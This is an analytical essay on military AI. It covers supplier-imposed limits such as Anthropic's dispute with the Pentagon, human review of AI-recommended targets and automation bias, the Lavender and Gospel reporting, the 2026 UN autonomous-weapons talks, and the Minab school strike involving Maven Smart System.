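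One argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know their products. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. An engine maker can likewise warn against flying above a certain altitude while leaving command to the air force. This comparison fits the limit on weapons better than the one on surveillance, which is mostly a judgement about rights. Anthropic argued that a promise to use Claude lawfully would not protect people enough from surveillance, because AI makes possible kinds of it that existing law was not written to address. A company may also not want to take part in something it considers wrong. Its refusal does the state little harm if other suppliers are available, and Hegseth told Anthropic that there were many. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to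 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

Each side has a stronger case before a contract is signed than after troops depend on the product. If a supplier states its limits in advance, the government can go elsewhere. Sabotaging or withdrawing a model during an operation would endanger the people relying on it, but the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to do either, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with a changeover. The government can reject a supplier's terms without trying to cut the company off from unrelated customers.

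Kane and Chaudhry see several problems in leaving core policy decisions to private companies, but think the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the sole judge of proper use. They also warn that the memorandum rewards suppliers that set the fewest limits on use at a time when the Pentagon cannot verify what any of them deliver.

### Models that a state can replace

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose to reduce dependence on suppliers through design. They argue that a supplier can influence military decisions without bad intent. The supplier can build restrictions into a model, change its behaviour in an update, threaten to withdraw it, or withhold the information needed to explain an output. Staff may also gradually adapt their work to whatever the main supplier's model does well.

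In Wei and Shu's design, commercial models supply analysis but never issue commands. Incoming data is labelled with its source and reliability. Software owned by the state sends each task to one or more models, converts the answers to a common format, and switches to a fallback if a model is unavailable. The state's rules determine which answers may go forward and which need further review. Authorised people approve any action, and a log records the model, version, prompts and human changes so that the army can investigate a mistake or return to an earlier version. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

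That is a good question to ask before signing a contract, but Wei and Shu ran no experiment to test the design. They also keep its internal methods secret, so outsiders cannot check how well it would work.

A common format could also make models look more interchangeable than they are. Suppose a headquarters nominates every vehicle that scores above 0.9. Above that score, the old model is right 95 per cent of the time and its replacement 80 per cent. In 200 nominations, errors would rise from 10 to 40, although the format and the cut-off had not changed. The army would have to test the replacement and choose a new cut-off before it needed to switch.

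State-owned software can add restrictions to a model's answers, but it cannot make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. The army would need another model without that restriction, and there may be none if all the best suppliers set the same limits. The state could also become dependent on whoever builds the software around the models. The Pentagon has used Claude mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, and it might find Palantir harder to replace than Claude.

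Replacement is slow even when the government wants it. In March the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, but it was apparently still removing it in late September. The lawsuits may have contributed to the delay. Security approval for a new system can take 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry. A spare model is therefore useful in a crisis only if the army has already tested it, obtained approval to run it and trained operators to use it.

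## Human judgement when AI recommends targets

Somebody at headquarters has to decide what to do with the targets a model recommends. Armed forces point to this person when they say that humans remain in charge. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, states the usual position that AI may support the process of finding and striking targets but may not control it. But if the person approving targets has no time or evidence to refuse one, the software may control the outcome even though the rules limit it to a supporting role.

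### What an approver can check

Suppose the launcher model recommends a vehicle parked beside a farmhouse. In 20 seconds, an analyst can look at the picture, read the score and the age of the image, and see whether the map shows a hospital nearby. That is enough to catch a gross mistake, such as a target in the wrong town, but the analyst has no time to open the report behind the second indicator, find out whether it came from the same drone as the first, or watch last night's video to see who sleeps in the house. Those checks might take 20 minutes, and some facts, such as whether a family came home this morning, may not be in any file.

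In an eight-hour shift without a break, one analyst can review 1,440 recommendations at 20 seconds each, or 24 at 20 minutes each. To give all 1,440 the longer review, headquarters would need 60 analysts.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that takes over part of the work of reviewing a proposed target by searching the surrounding area for protected places. It always uses the US military's global No Strike List of civilian facilities, and commanders choose the radius, any further lists and the number of checks. A clear result means only that nothing on those lists lies within that radius. The No Strike List can be out of date, so the result may look the same whether the area has no protected places or has a new clinic that is missing from the list.

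Faster recommendations leave people less time to judge each target. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes an American tool, built on AI agents, that is meant to do what the title says. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn statement, quoted by Task & Purpose, that AI helped the military hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran campaign. That is about one every three minutes, but many teams worked at once, so we can't tell from this figure how long anyone spent on each target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

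The screen's design can also influence an analyst's decision. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation, a tired analyst has a reason to approve. If the screen shows three indicators in favour of a target and has no space for evidence against it, the analyst may not think to look for any.

A more accurate model can make reviewers worse at catching its errors, because people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for an object. They missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained it, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Suppose analysts miss wrong recommendations at the same rates. If 10 per cent of 1,440 recommendations were wrong, analysts would let through about 23 of the 144.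 If the model improved until only 1 per cent were wrong, they would let through about four of the 14. The tenfold drop in wrong recommendations would therefore reduce the number that get through only about fivefold.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender's output concerns people. The least disputed evidence about the pace of target production comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military. In a 2023 interview, he said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new AI-supported targeting division produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. Even that increase would not have forced anyone to hurry, because reviewing 100 targets for 20 minutes each takes just over 33 hours of work, which five analysts could do in a day.

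Most reporting on Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had selected and judged about 90 per cent to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed wide use of its lists. On this account, the reported 10 per cent error rate is a share of the people Lavender flagged, not of the civilians it examined. One officer said the system's developers had used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Another described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The officers also said that in the first weeks the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

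The Israeli military rejected much of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions, and that it assesses proportionality for each strike. It denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the day of the Hamas attack let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement, but said its forces had followed the law.

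Anything beyond these two accounts is inference. They disagree about what Lavender is, but they disagree less about the checks than they seem to, because analysts can be required to verify each target without being told how long to spend on it. Six officers can describe what they saw but cannot establish how common it was. Records of when analysts opened and closed each file could show this, but Israel has not published any.

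Lavender reportedly flagged 37,000 names. One person spending 20 seconds on each could review them all in 26 shifts. At 20 minutes each, the work would take 12,333 hours, which 50 analysts could finish in 31 days. That seems feasible for an army that had just called up about 300,000 reservists, although few of them were trained intelligence analysts. If the officers' account is accurate, the checks were brief largely because of choices about staffing and pace, not because of the software.

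### Experiments on trusting machines too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested it in 2024 with a simulated decision to kill. In two experiments, 558 students and online volunteers saw a rapid series of aerial pictures marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then returned without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

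In experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, a robot gave participants random advice. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their answer most of the time, and about two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time and their final answers about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The researchers deliberately made the task hard, and people who are unsure have some reason to listen to an adviser. Analysts with a clear image and a second source should be harder to sway than those with 20 seconds and a blurred image, whose position is closer to that of these volunteers.

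In a 2024 experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, and Lauren Kahn tested how experience with AI affects people's reliance on its advice. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received a suggestion said to come from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most experienced. A short introductory course could therefore move an officer from too little trust to too much. People also relied on the advice more when the task was harder and when they were less sure of themselves.

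A 20-hour course on using AI did not stop doctors from being misled by incorrect AI advice in a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues. All 44 doctors had completed the course before diagnosing written cases with recommendations from a language model. The researchers inserted errors into some of the recommendations given to half the doctors. That half scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who received correct advice. The trial was small and tested medical decisions, not targeting, but its subjects were professionals working in their own field with time to think.

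Evidence about serving officers is scarcer and mostly concerns attitudes. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at two American war colleges in 2023 and found that they could support the use of AI-enabled weapons they did not trust. Officers who report distrust in a questionnaire may still approve a recommendation after reviewing dozens in one night. An army could test this by inserting known errors into the recommendations that officers review during exercises, and recording how many they reject when given 20 seconds, two minutes or 20 minutes.

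### Trusting them too little

People also undervalue accurate advice from machines. In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, an AI read chest X-rays more accurately than most of the participating radiologists. Showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave the predictions too little weight.

Air defence crews have made fatal mistakes both by acting against correct system data and by accepting a system's error. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was diving towards them, and the captain fired. In March 2003 an American Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot's operators had seconds to decide, accepted the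 classification and fired, killing both airmen. A rule telling crews always to follow the machine would have helped only in the first case.

Pairing a person with an AI does not guarantee better results. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve performance where people were better than the AI and reduce it where the AI was better, presumably because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule advice on it.

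Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the software made them think first, for example by having them decide before seeing its answer. Participants disliked the designs that worked best, so a headquarters that judges software by user satisfaction could easily remove the features that make its staff less likely to follow wrong advice.

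### What a reasonable commander would do

The reasonable commander test goes back to the trials that followed the Second World War. A tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of wanton destruction in northern Norway. Rendulic had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind, but the judges considered how the situation had appeared at the time. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia put the test for proportionality in more general terms in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

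The test protects a commander who makes an honest mistake, but not a careless one. The information available includes what the army knows about its software. If testers have reported that the launcher model fails in snow, a commander who accepts its output in a snowstorm has not made reasonable use of that report. If the testers never told anyone at headquarters, the commander has a better defence and the fault lies earlier in the process.

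The reasonable commander test may not stay demanding. Once every headquarters uses such a tool, following its recommendations may seem reasonable simply because most commanders do it, even if they have only 20 seconds to review each one. To prevent this, judges and lawyers would have to ask what a commander could have checked, not only what other commanders usually check. Overruling the tool may also come to seem reckless, particularly if a log shows that it warned of civilians, and that would be a healthy change.

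A recommendation can also change the weighing of proportionality. Suppose software identifies a man as an enemy commander, in a house where a strike would be expected to kill four civilians. Let p be the probability that the identification is right, and A the military advantage of killing the commander. If it is wrong, the man is a fifth civilian and the strike gains nothing. The expected civilian deaths are

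4 + (1 − p),

and the expected advantage is pA. At p = 0.9 that means 4.1 deaths for 0.9A. At p = 0.6 it means 4.4 deaths for 0.6A, or about 60 per cent more harm for the same expected advantage. The law uses no such ratio, but it does speak of harm "expected" and advantage "anticipated", so doubt about who the man is should count here as well as in deciding whether he may be a target at all. A screen that shows "enemy commander" and "4 civilians" in separate boxes invites the approver to treat the first as certain.

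The figure of four may also be misleading. It could mean that four people live in the house, or that there is a one-in-five chance that 20 people are sheltering there. A commander might decide differently in the two cases.

A preset limit on expected civilian deaths can be a useful safeguard if officers must seek higher approval to exceed it. But it becomes unlawful in practice if they treat every strike below it as acceptable, because the military advantage of killing one junior fighter may not justify 15 civilian deaths, or even two. Software makes this mistake more tempting because it can nominate thousands of low-ranking people whom staff would not previously have had time to find.

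### Three standards for human control

Governments agree that humans must keep some role but disagree on how to describe it. The British group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many states and campaigners have adopted it. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November talks in Geneva, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to act now to preserve such control. The phrase suggests that people must at least understand a system and be able to direct it, so merely clicking is not enough.

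The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the British phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" set no such minimum and let the armed forces decide what is appropriate. The chair of the UN expert group tried to combine the different terms in a 2025 background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

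An analyst who approved 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift, or one every 20 seconds, would probably fail a serious test of meaningful control. None of the three standards sets a numerical limit, and under the American and British ones the result would depend on the circumstances. Twenty seconds might be more than enough if every target were a missile flying towards a city, but it would be indefensible if the targets were men in apartment blocks. The American and British standards allow for this difference better, but the stricter requirement of meaningful control makes it harder for an army to excuse its conduct.

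In *The End of the Loop*, Major Jason DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control for the whole of targeting, and should first stop using the phrase "human in the loop". Whether someone is in the loop depends on how the loop is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but only supervises it if the loop is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The phrase also sets no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement, and it draws attention away from people who shaped the system earlier. In DiNapoli's view, American practice already amounts to meaningful human control in a disjointed form, but the rules leave a gap where AI helps to develop targets, which is where tools like Lavender operate.

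### Attacks without live approval

If the quality of control matters more than the presence of an approver, some attacks may be permissible without one. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher made the legal case for this in their 2013 article *'Out of the Loop'*. The law of war requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, but it does not require them to do so in the last seconds. A commander can judge this before launch if the weapon's task is narrow enough for the judgement to remain sound. For example, a commander might launch a drone that may attack only tanks, for ten minutes, over a stretch of desert that other aircraft have just searched for civilians. That commander has decided more about each attack than an analyst who approves a name every 20 seconds. A live approver would add little and could make a mistake, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

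The argument weakens in busier places and on longer flights, because the commander's knowledge goes out of date. It is weakest when the targets are people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. It wants to ban such use and, when the targets are objects, to limit the weapons to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Other objects, such as a bus carrying soldiers, may return to civilian use within hours.

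This position could allow the drone over the desert, so the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Some opponents would still object that it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill, however well it chooses. No accuracy test could answer that objection, but the objection is weaker when the target is an uncrewed radar.

### What the UN talks produced

The draft that governments took to Geneva in August 2026 contained much of what the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted. According to the ICRC, it required human judgement and control, listed practical measures to secure them, and required systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. But it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, and it did not ban targeting people.

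More safeguards were removed on the last day of the September session. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), written for Xinhua about the same investigation, reports that they also removed the demands for predictable and reliable operation and for attention to ethics. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

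The expert group adopted the shortened report by consensus on 4 September. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), still calls it a diplomatic breakthrough, but finds its central definition unclear. The definition still depends on attacking without human intervention, but the weapons and components now need only be "operating together", where earlier drafts required functional integration. Without that requirement, a sensor or an analysis program in a loose network might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it can supply data to one, and might then need legal review. It is uncertain whether governments intended this.

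Even the broader definition probably leaves out a system whose targets a person approves one at a time, since approval is a form of intervention. Like the American exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, the definition does not depend on how carefully the person examines each target. A system could therefore fall outside any future treaty because an analyst approves its targets, even if the analyst has only 20 seconds for each one. The two governments removed the provision that came closest to addressing this problem, which concerned human review of AI-selected targets.

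In November the treaty's review conference had to decide whether to start negotiations. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the conference works by consensus. Løvold (2026), a treaty supporter, gives a critical account of the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

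The new mandate is to draft an instrument by 2028, but the instrument's legal force is undecided. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a "significant step forward". That description is defensible, since more than ten years of talks had produced no drafting mandate. But Russia and the United States can each veto the result, and Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

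### The revised American targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026, which became public in June when Bloomberg reported on internal documents. Citing that report, Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, says the revision opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets. Sputnik, a Russian state agency with an interest in making the Pentagon look reckless, gives more detail from the same report in *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026). According to Sputnik, humans initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine envisages a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Sputnik adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress may require fully autonomous systems. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision followed a comprehensive review over several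 years.

The doctrine also seems to have influenced, or at least not displaced, guidance on protecting civilians. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) reports that the service has aligned its targeting manual with updates to the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions, and added requirements on reducing and responding to civilian harm.

The change in who starts an attack could matter more than any of the definitions. A target that nobody has time to check is left alone if a person must start each attack, but it is struck if the software starts the attack and a person may only stop it. For example, if an analyst receives 1,440 recommendations in a shift and gets through nine in ten, the software attacks the other 144 only under the second rule.

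## The Minab school strike and responsibility for it

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, US forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, with children inside. This happened even though American procedure required people to approve every target. Most of the evidence published since points to an old record that nobody corrected. Critics quickly blamed AI, which the Pentagon was using to help choose targets, and the evidence doesn't rule out fault in the software or among the people who relied on it.

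### The strike and the dead

A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council published its findings on 17 September. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the mission placed the attack between 10.30 and 11.30 in the morning and identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. It counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved.

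A father, Abdollah Karyanipak, told The Washington Post that the school had phoned parents at about 11.10 to ask them to collect their children. He was waiting at the door ten minutes later when the attack began, and his sons, aged seven and eight, were killed. The provincial governor put the attack earlier, at 10.45. On either account, the campaign had been under way for about an hour or more.

Reported death tolls differ. On 11 March, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) quoted Iran's ambassador in Geneva as saying that 150 students had died. The same day, The New York Times (2026) reported that Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more, most of them children. Iranian state media have also given the figure 168. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports this as the total,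 while Egypt Independent reports it as the number of children killed and adds 14 adults. The UN mission counted at least 156 dead.

The conflict-research group Airwars identified 157 victims by name. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* lists 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. Airwars' estimate of 157 to 168 victims is probably the best available, because anyone can check its list of names.

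The UN mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missiles were precise and the Americans were mistaken about what the building was.

### Maven Smart System in the campaign

US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, used Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that staff use it to plan a strike by clicking and dragging, in minutes instead of hours or days. The software combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, can suggest targets, and helps staff work out which munitions and how much fuel a strike needs. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. Dataconomy reports that the system has more than 20,000 active users and over 150 sources of data.

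According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (11 March), Maven suggested targets during planning for Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The software also helped evaluate strikes afterwards. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials gave a similar account, saying the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. By 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day.

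The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but it is not entirely clear what "suggested" means. The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could be right if most of the suggestions were places already on American lists, which the software retrieved and ranked. This matters for Minab because a tool that ranks an old entry highly may have drawn someone's attention to it, even though it did not discover a new target.

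Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Rozouvan (2026), in *Special Report*, writes that elements of Palantir's software can be automated so that an operator approves a target and the system then connects the sensor to the weapon. In that setup, someone has to catch a false description of a building before or during approval.

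### How a school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains a database of thousands of possible targets. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its information current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the responsible agency in this case was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. If the people doing the work were also unsure who was responsible, each office could have assumed that the other was updating the entry.

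The school building had once belonged to the naval base. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post dated the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. Watchtowers were removed, a sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Google Earth shows a play area from as early as 2017. The school also had a website, and Albergotti, citing Reuters, notes that it appeared in Iranian business listings. The most obvious signs had been visible for about nine years before the strike.

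The Times reported on 11 March that the DIA's target coding still labelled the school a military target when Central Command received it, and that officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates. The report relied on unnamed people briefed on a preliminary military inquiry. Ali and Stewart had two sources of their own who said much the same.

Published accounts differ on what the planners thought was inside the building. One of The Washington Post's sources said the planners had identified it as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the UN mission said the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. These accounts might all be true if planners acted on a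 report about the commander and targeted a building whose description was a decade old. The target file would show what they believed, but the Pentagon has not released it.

According to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and left a note. The people who prepared the attack missed the note, and the systems involved did not exchange information. The Los Angeles Times presented these as the two central failures that investigators had found.

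CNN reported a more damaging claim in July. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources said that senior officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The platform staff used to develop targets contained alerts about this. If the sources are right, the problem went beyond a lost note, because the Americans knew in general that some of their information was years out of date.

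Staffing may partly explain the strike. The Washington Post's source thought the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Central Command. According to the Times, the agency had also historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. Human Rights Watch points out that US forces had improved their procedures in recent years, partly by using teams to advise on the civilian surroundings of a target. In March 2025, news outlets reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the offices that supported this work. It is hard to tell from outside how much difference those cuts made at Minab.

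Analysts may also have expected the software to warn them about an outdated entry. In this familiar form of automation bias, people who are used to seeing alerts assume that a record without one is current. CNN's sources describe the opposite failure, in which people went ahead despite alerts. Both can happen in the same headquarters, particularly if so many entries carry warnings that staff stop paying attention to them.

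Lack of time is a poor excuse for not checking a target chosen in advance. Spending 20 minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets, enough to compare a recent satellite image with an older one, would take 333 hours, or two weeks for three analysts working eight hours a day. At two hours per target, the same two weeks would require 18 analysts. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" building their target lists, and they also chose the day the war would start. The excuse would be better if the school was among the hundreds of locations that planners added in the last weeks, or if the report about the commander came in late, but neither has been established.

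Something similar happened in May 1999, before Maven existed, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war over Kosovo, killing three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was spread thin.

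### Several checks on one record

In the US military, intelligence officers and lawyers normally check a proposed target before a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it. It seems unlikely that all of them would miss a school, but how unlikely depends on what each of them looks at.

Let each of three checks miss 10 per cent of wrong targets. If they miss them for unrelated reasons, a wrong target gets past all three with probability

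0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 per cent. If each check consists of reading the same stale record, an entry that fools one reader can fool them all, and up to 10 per cent get through, a hundred times as many.

Most real procedures fall between these two cases. Let s be the probability that an error in the shared record fools everybody, and let m be the probability that a check otherwise misses a wrong target for some reason of its own. The chance that n checks all miss it is then

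s + (1 − s)mⁿ.

The table keeps each check's miss rate at 10 per cent and varies how much of that rate comes from the shared record. It shows how many of 100 wrong targets get through.

| Share of each check's misses caused by the shared record | Three checks | Four checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| One in ten | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Half | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| All | 10 | 10 |

Even a small weakness shared by all the checks accounts for most of the wrong targets they let through. When it causes only one in ten of each check's misses, three checks let through about 11 times as many wrong targets as independent ones would, and a fourth check with the same weakness barely helps. A mediocre check that uses different evidence helps more. If all three existing checks depend on the record, adding a comparison of satellite images that misses 30 per cent of errors reduces the number getting through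 from 10 to 3.

If the file describes a naval building, the lawyer correctly advises that a naval building is a lawful target. The approving officer then sees that intelligence staff and a lawyer have both cleared it, and may treat their clearances as two separate reasons for confidence, although both rest on the same old label.

According to Albergotti, reviewers look at targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly they can send a target for analysis by computer vision software that compares old and new images. This check could have broken the pattern, but Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone requested it for Minab. Reviewers who trust the record have little reason to request the comparison, so it happens only when their own review has already raised a doubt. Running it on every fixed target would remove the need for a reviewer to notice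 something wrong first.

### The argument over AI's part

The investigators considered early on whether AI had caused the mistake. Officials told The New York Times on 11 March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. A week later, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in selecting the target. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had prepared for a war with Iran for decades.

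These accounts make it unlikely that a model invented the target. They are much weaker evidence of how the software handled the entry, since they come from unnamed people and most date from the first three weeks, before the inquiry's findings reached Central Command. Maven could have retrieved the stale record, ranked it highly and displayed it without showing its age. It could also have added so many targets that staff spent less time on the old ones. Three people who know the vetting process told the Post that older targets may have missed an updated check because of the campaign's speed and scale. Investigators could also find that the software did not choose the school but that staff relied on it too heavily.

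Air Force Times mentions Minab near the 2024 figures comparing Maven's recognition accuracy with people's, but those figures have little bearing on this case. The building was already in the database under the wrong description, so nobody needed a model to recognise it in an image.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake, since it can read far more than human staff and even an internet search could have found the school. That may be true of a system set up to look for contrary evidence. But a language model asked to summarise the DIA's file would have repeated that the site was a naval facility. To catch the error, it would need the analyst's note, recent images and public listings, and an instruction to report any conflicts with the official label. The Decoder writes that AI is supposed to close the gaps the inquiry exposed. Connecting the systems would help with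 or without AI, provided that someone has the job of resolving the conflicts.

Palantir answers criticism of Maven by saying that its customers make the decisions. *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls* reports that Louis Mosley, who heads the company in Britain, told the BBC that the policy on who may make which decision is up to the armed forces. By the same reasoning, the agencies that supply the data would be responsible for its accuracy. This is partly fair, since Palantir does not keep the DIA's database, but a supplier does influence what users notice. The software's design partly determines whether the screen shows the date of the last check beside the target's name, and whether an officer can approve an entry that nobody has checked for ten years.

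### The unpublished inquiry

As of the latest news, in mid-October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. Reuters reported on 5 March that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. Two days later President Trump blamed Iran, then said he would accept the inquiry's result. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a Jerusalem Post article citing CNN, reports that an independent investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike.

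Egypt Independent says that the findings reached Central Command in April. An official explained the delay since then by saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In July, CNN also reported that the Pentagon had put off an intelligence review connected with the strike, and the Associated Press (2026) quoted an official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

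Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg story of 15 October that the Minab school report had been nearly finished for months. Advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth had reportedly told staff that it would come out after the 3 November election at the earliest. The Pentagon may have released it since, but there is no sign that it has.

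Members of Congress have asked for answers at least twice. In March, more than 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran and whether the Pentagon planned to investigate the school attack as a war crime. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the investigation into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls for a hearing on how US forces now distinguish civilians from combatants, including the role of AI.

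### The responsibility of the state

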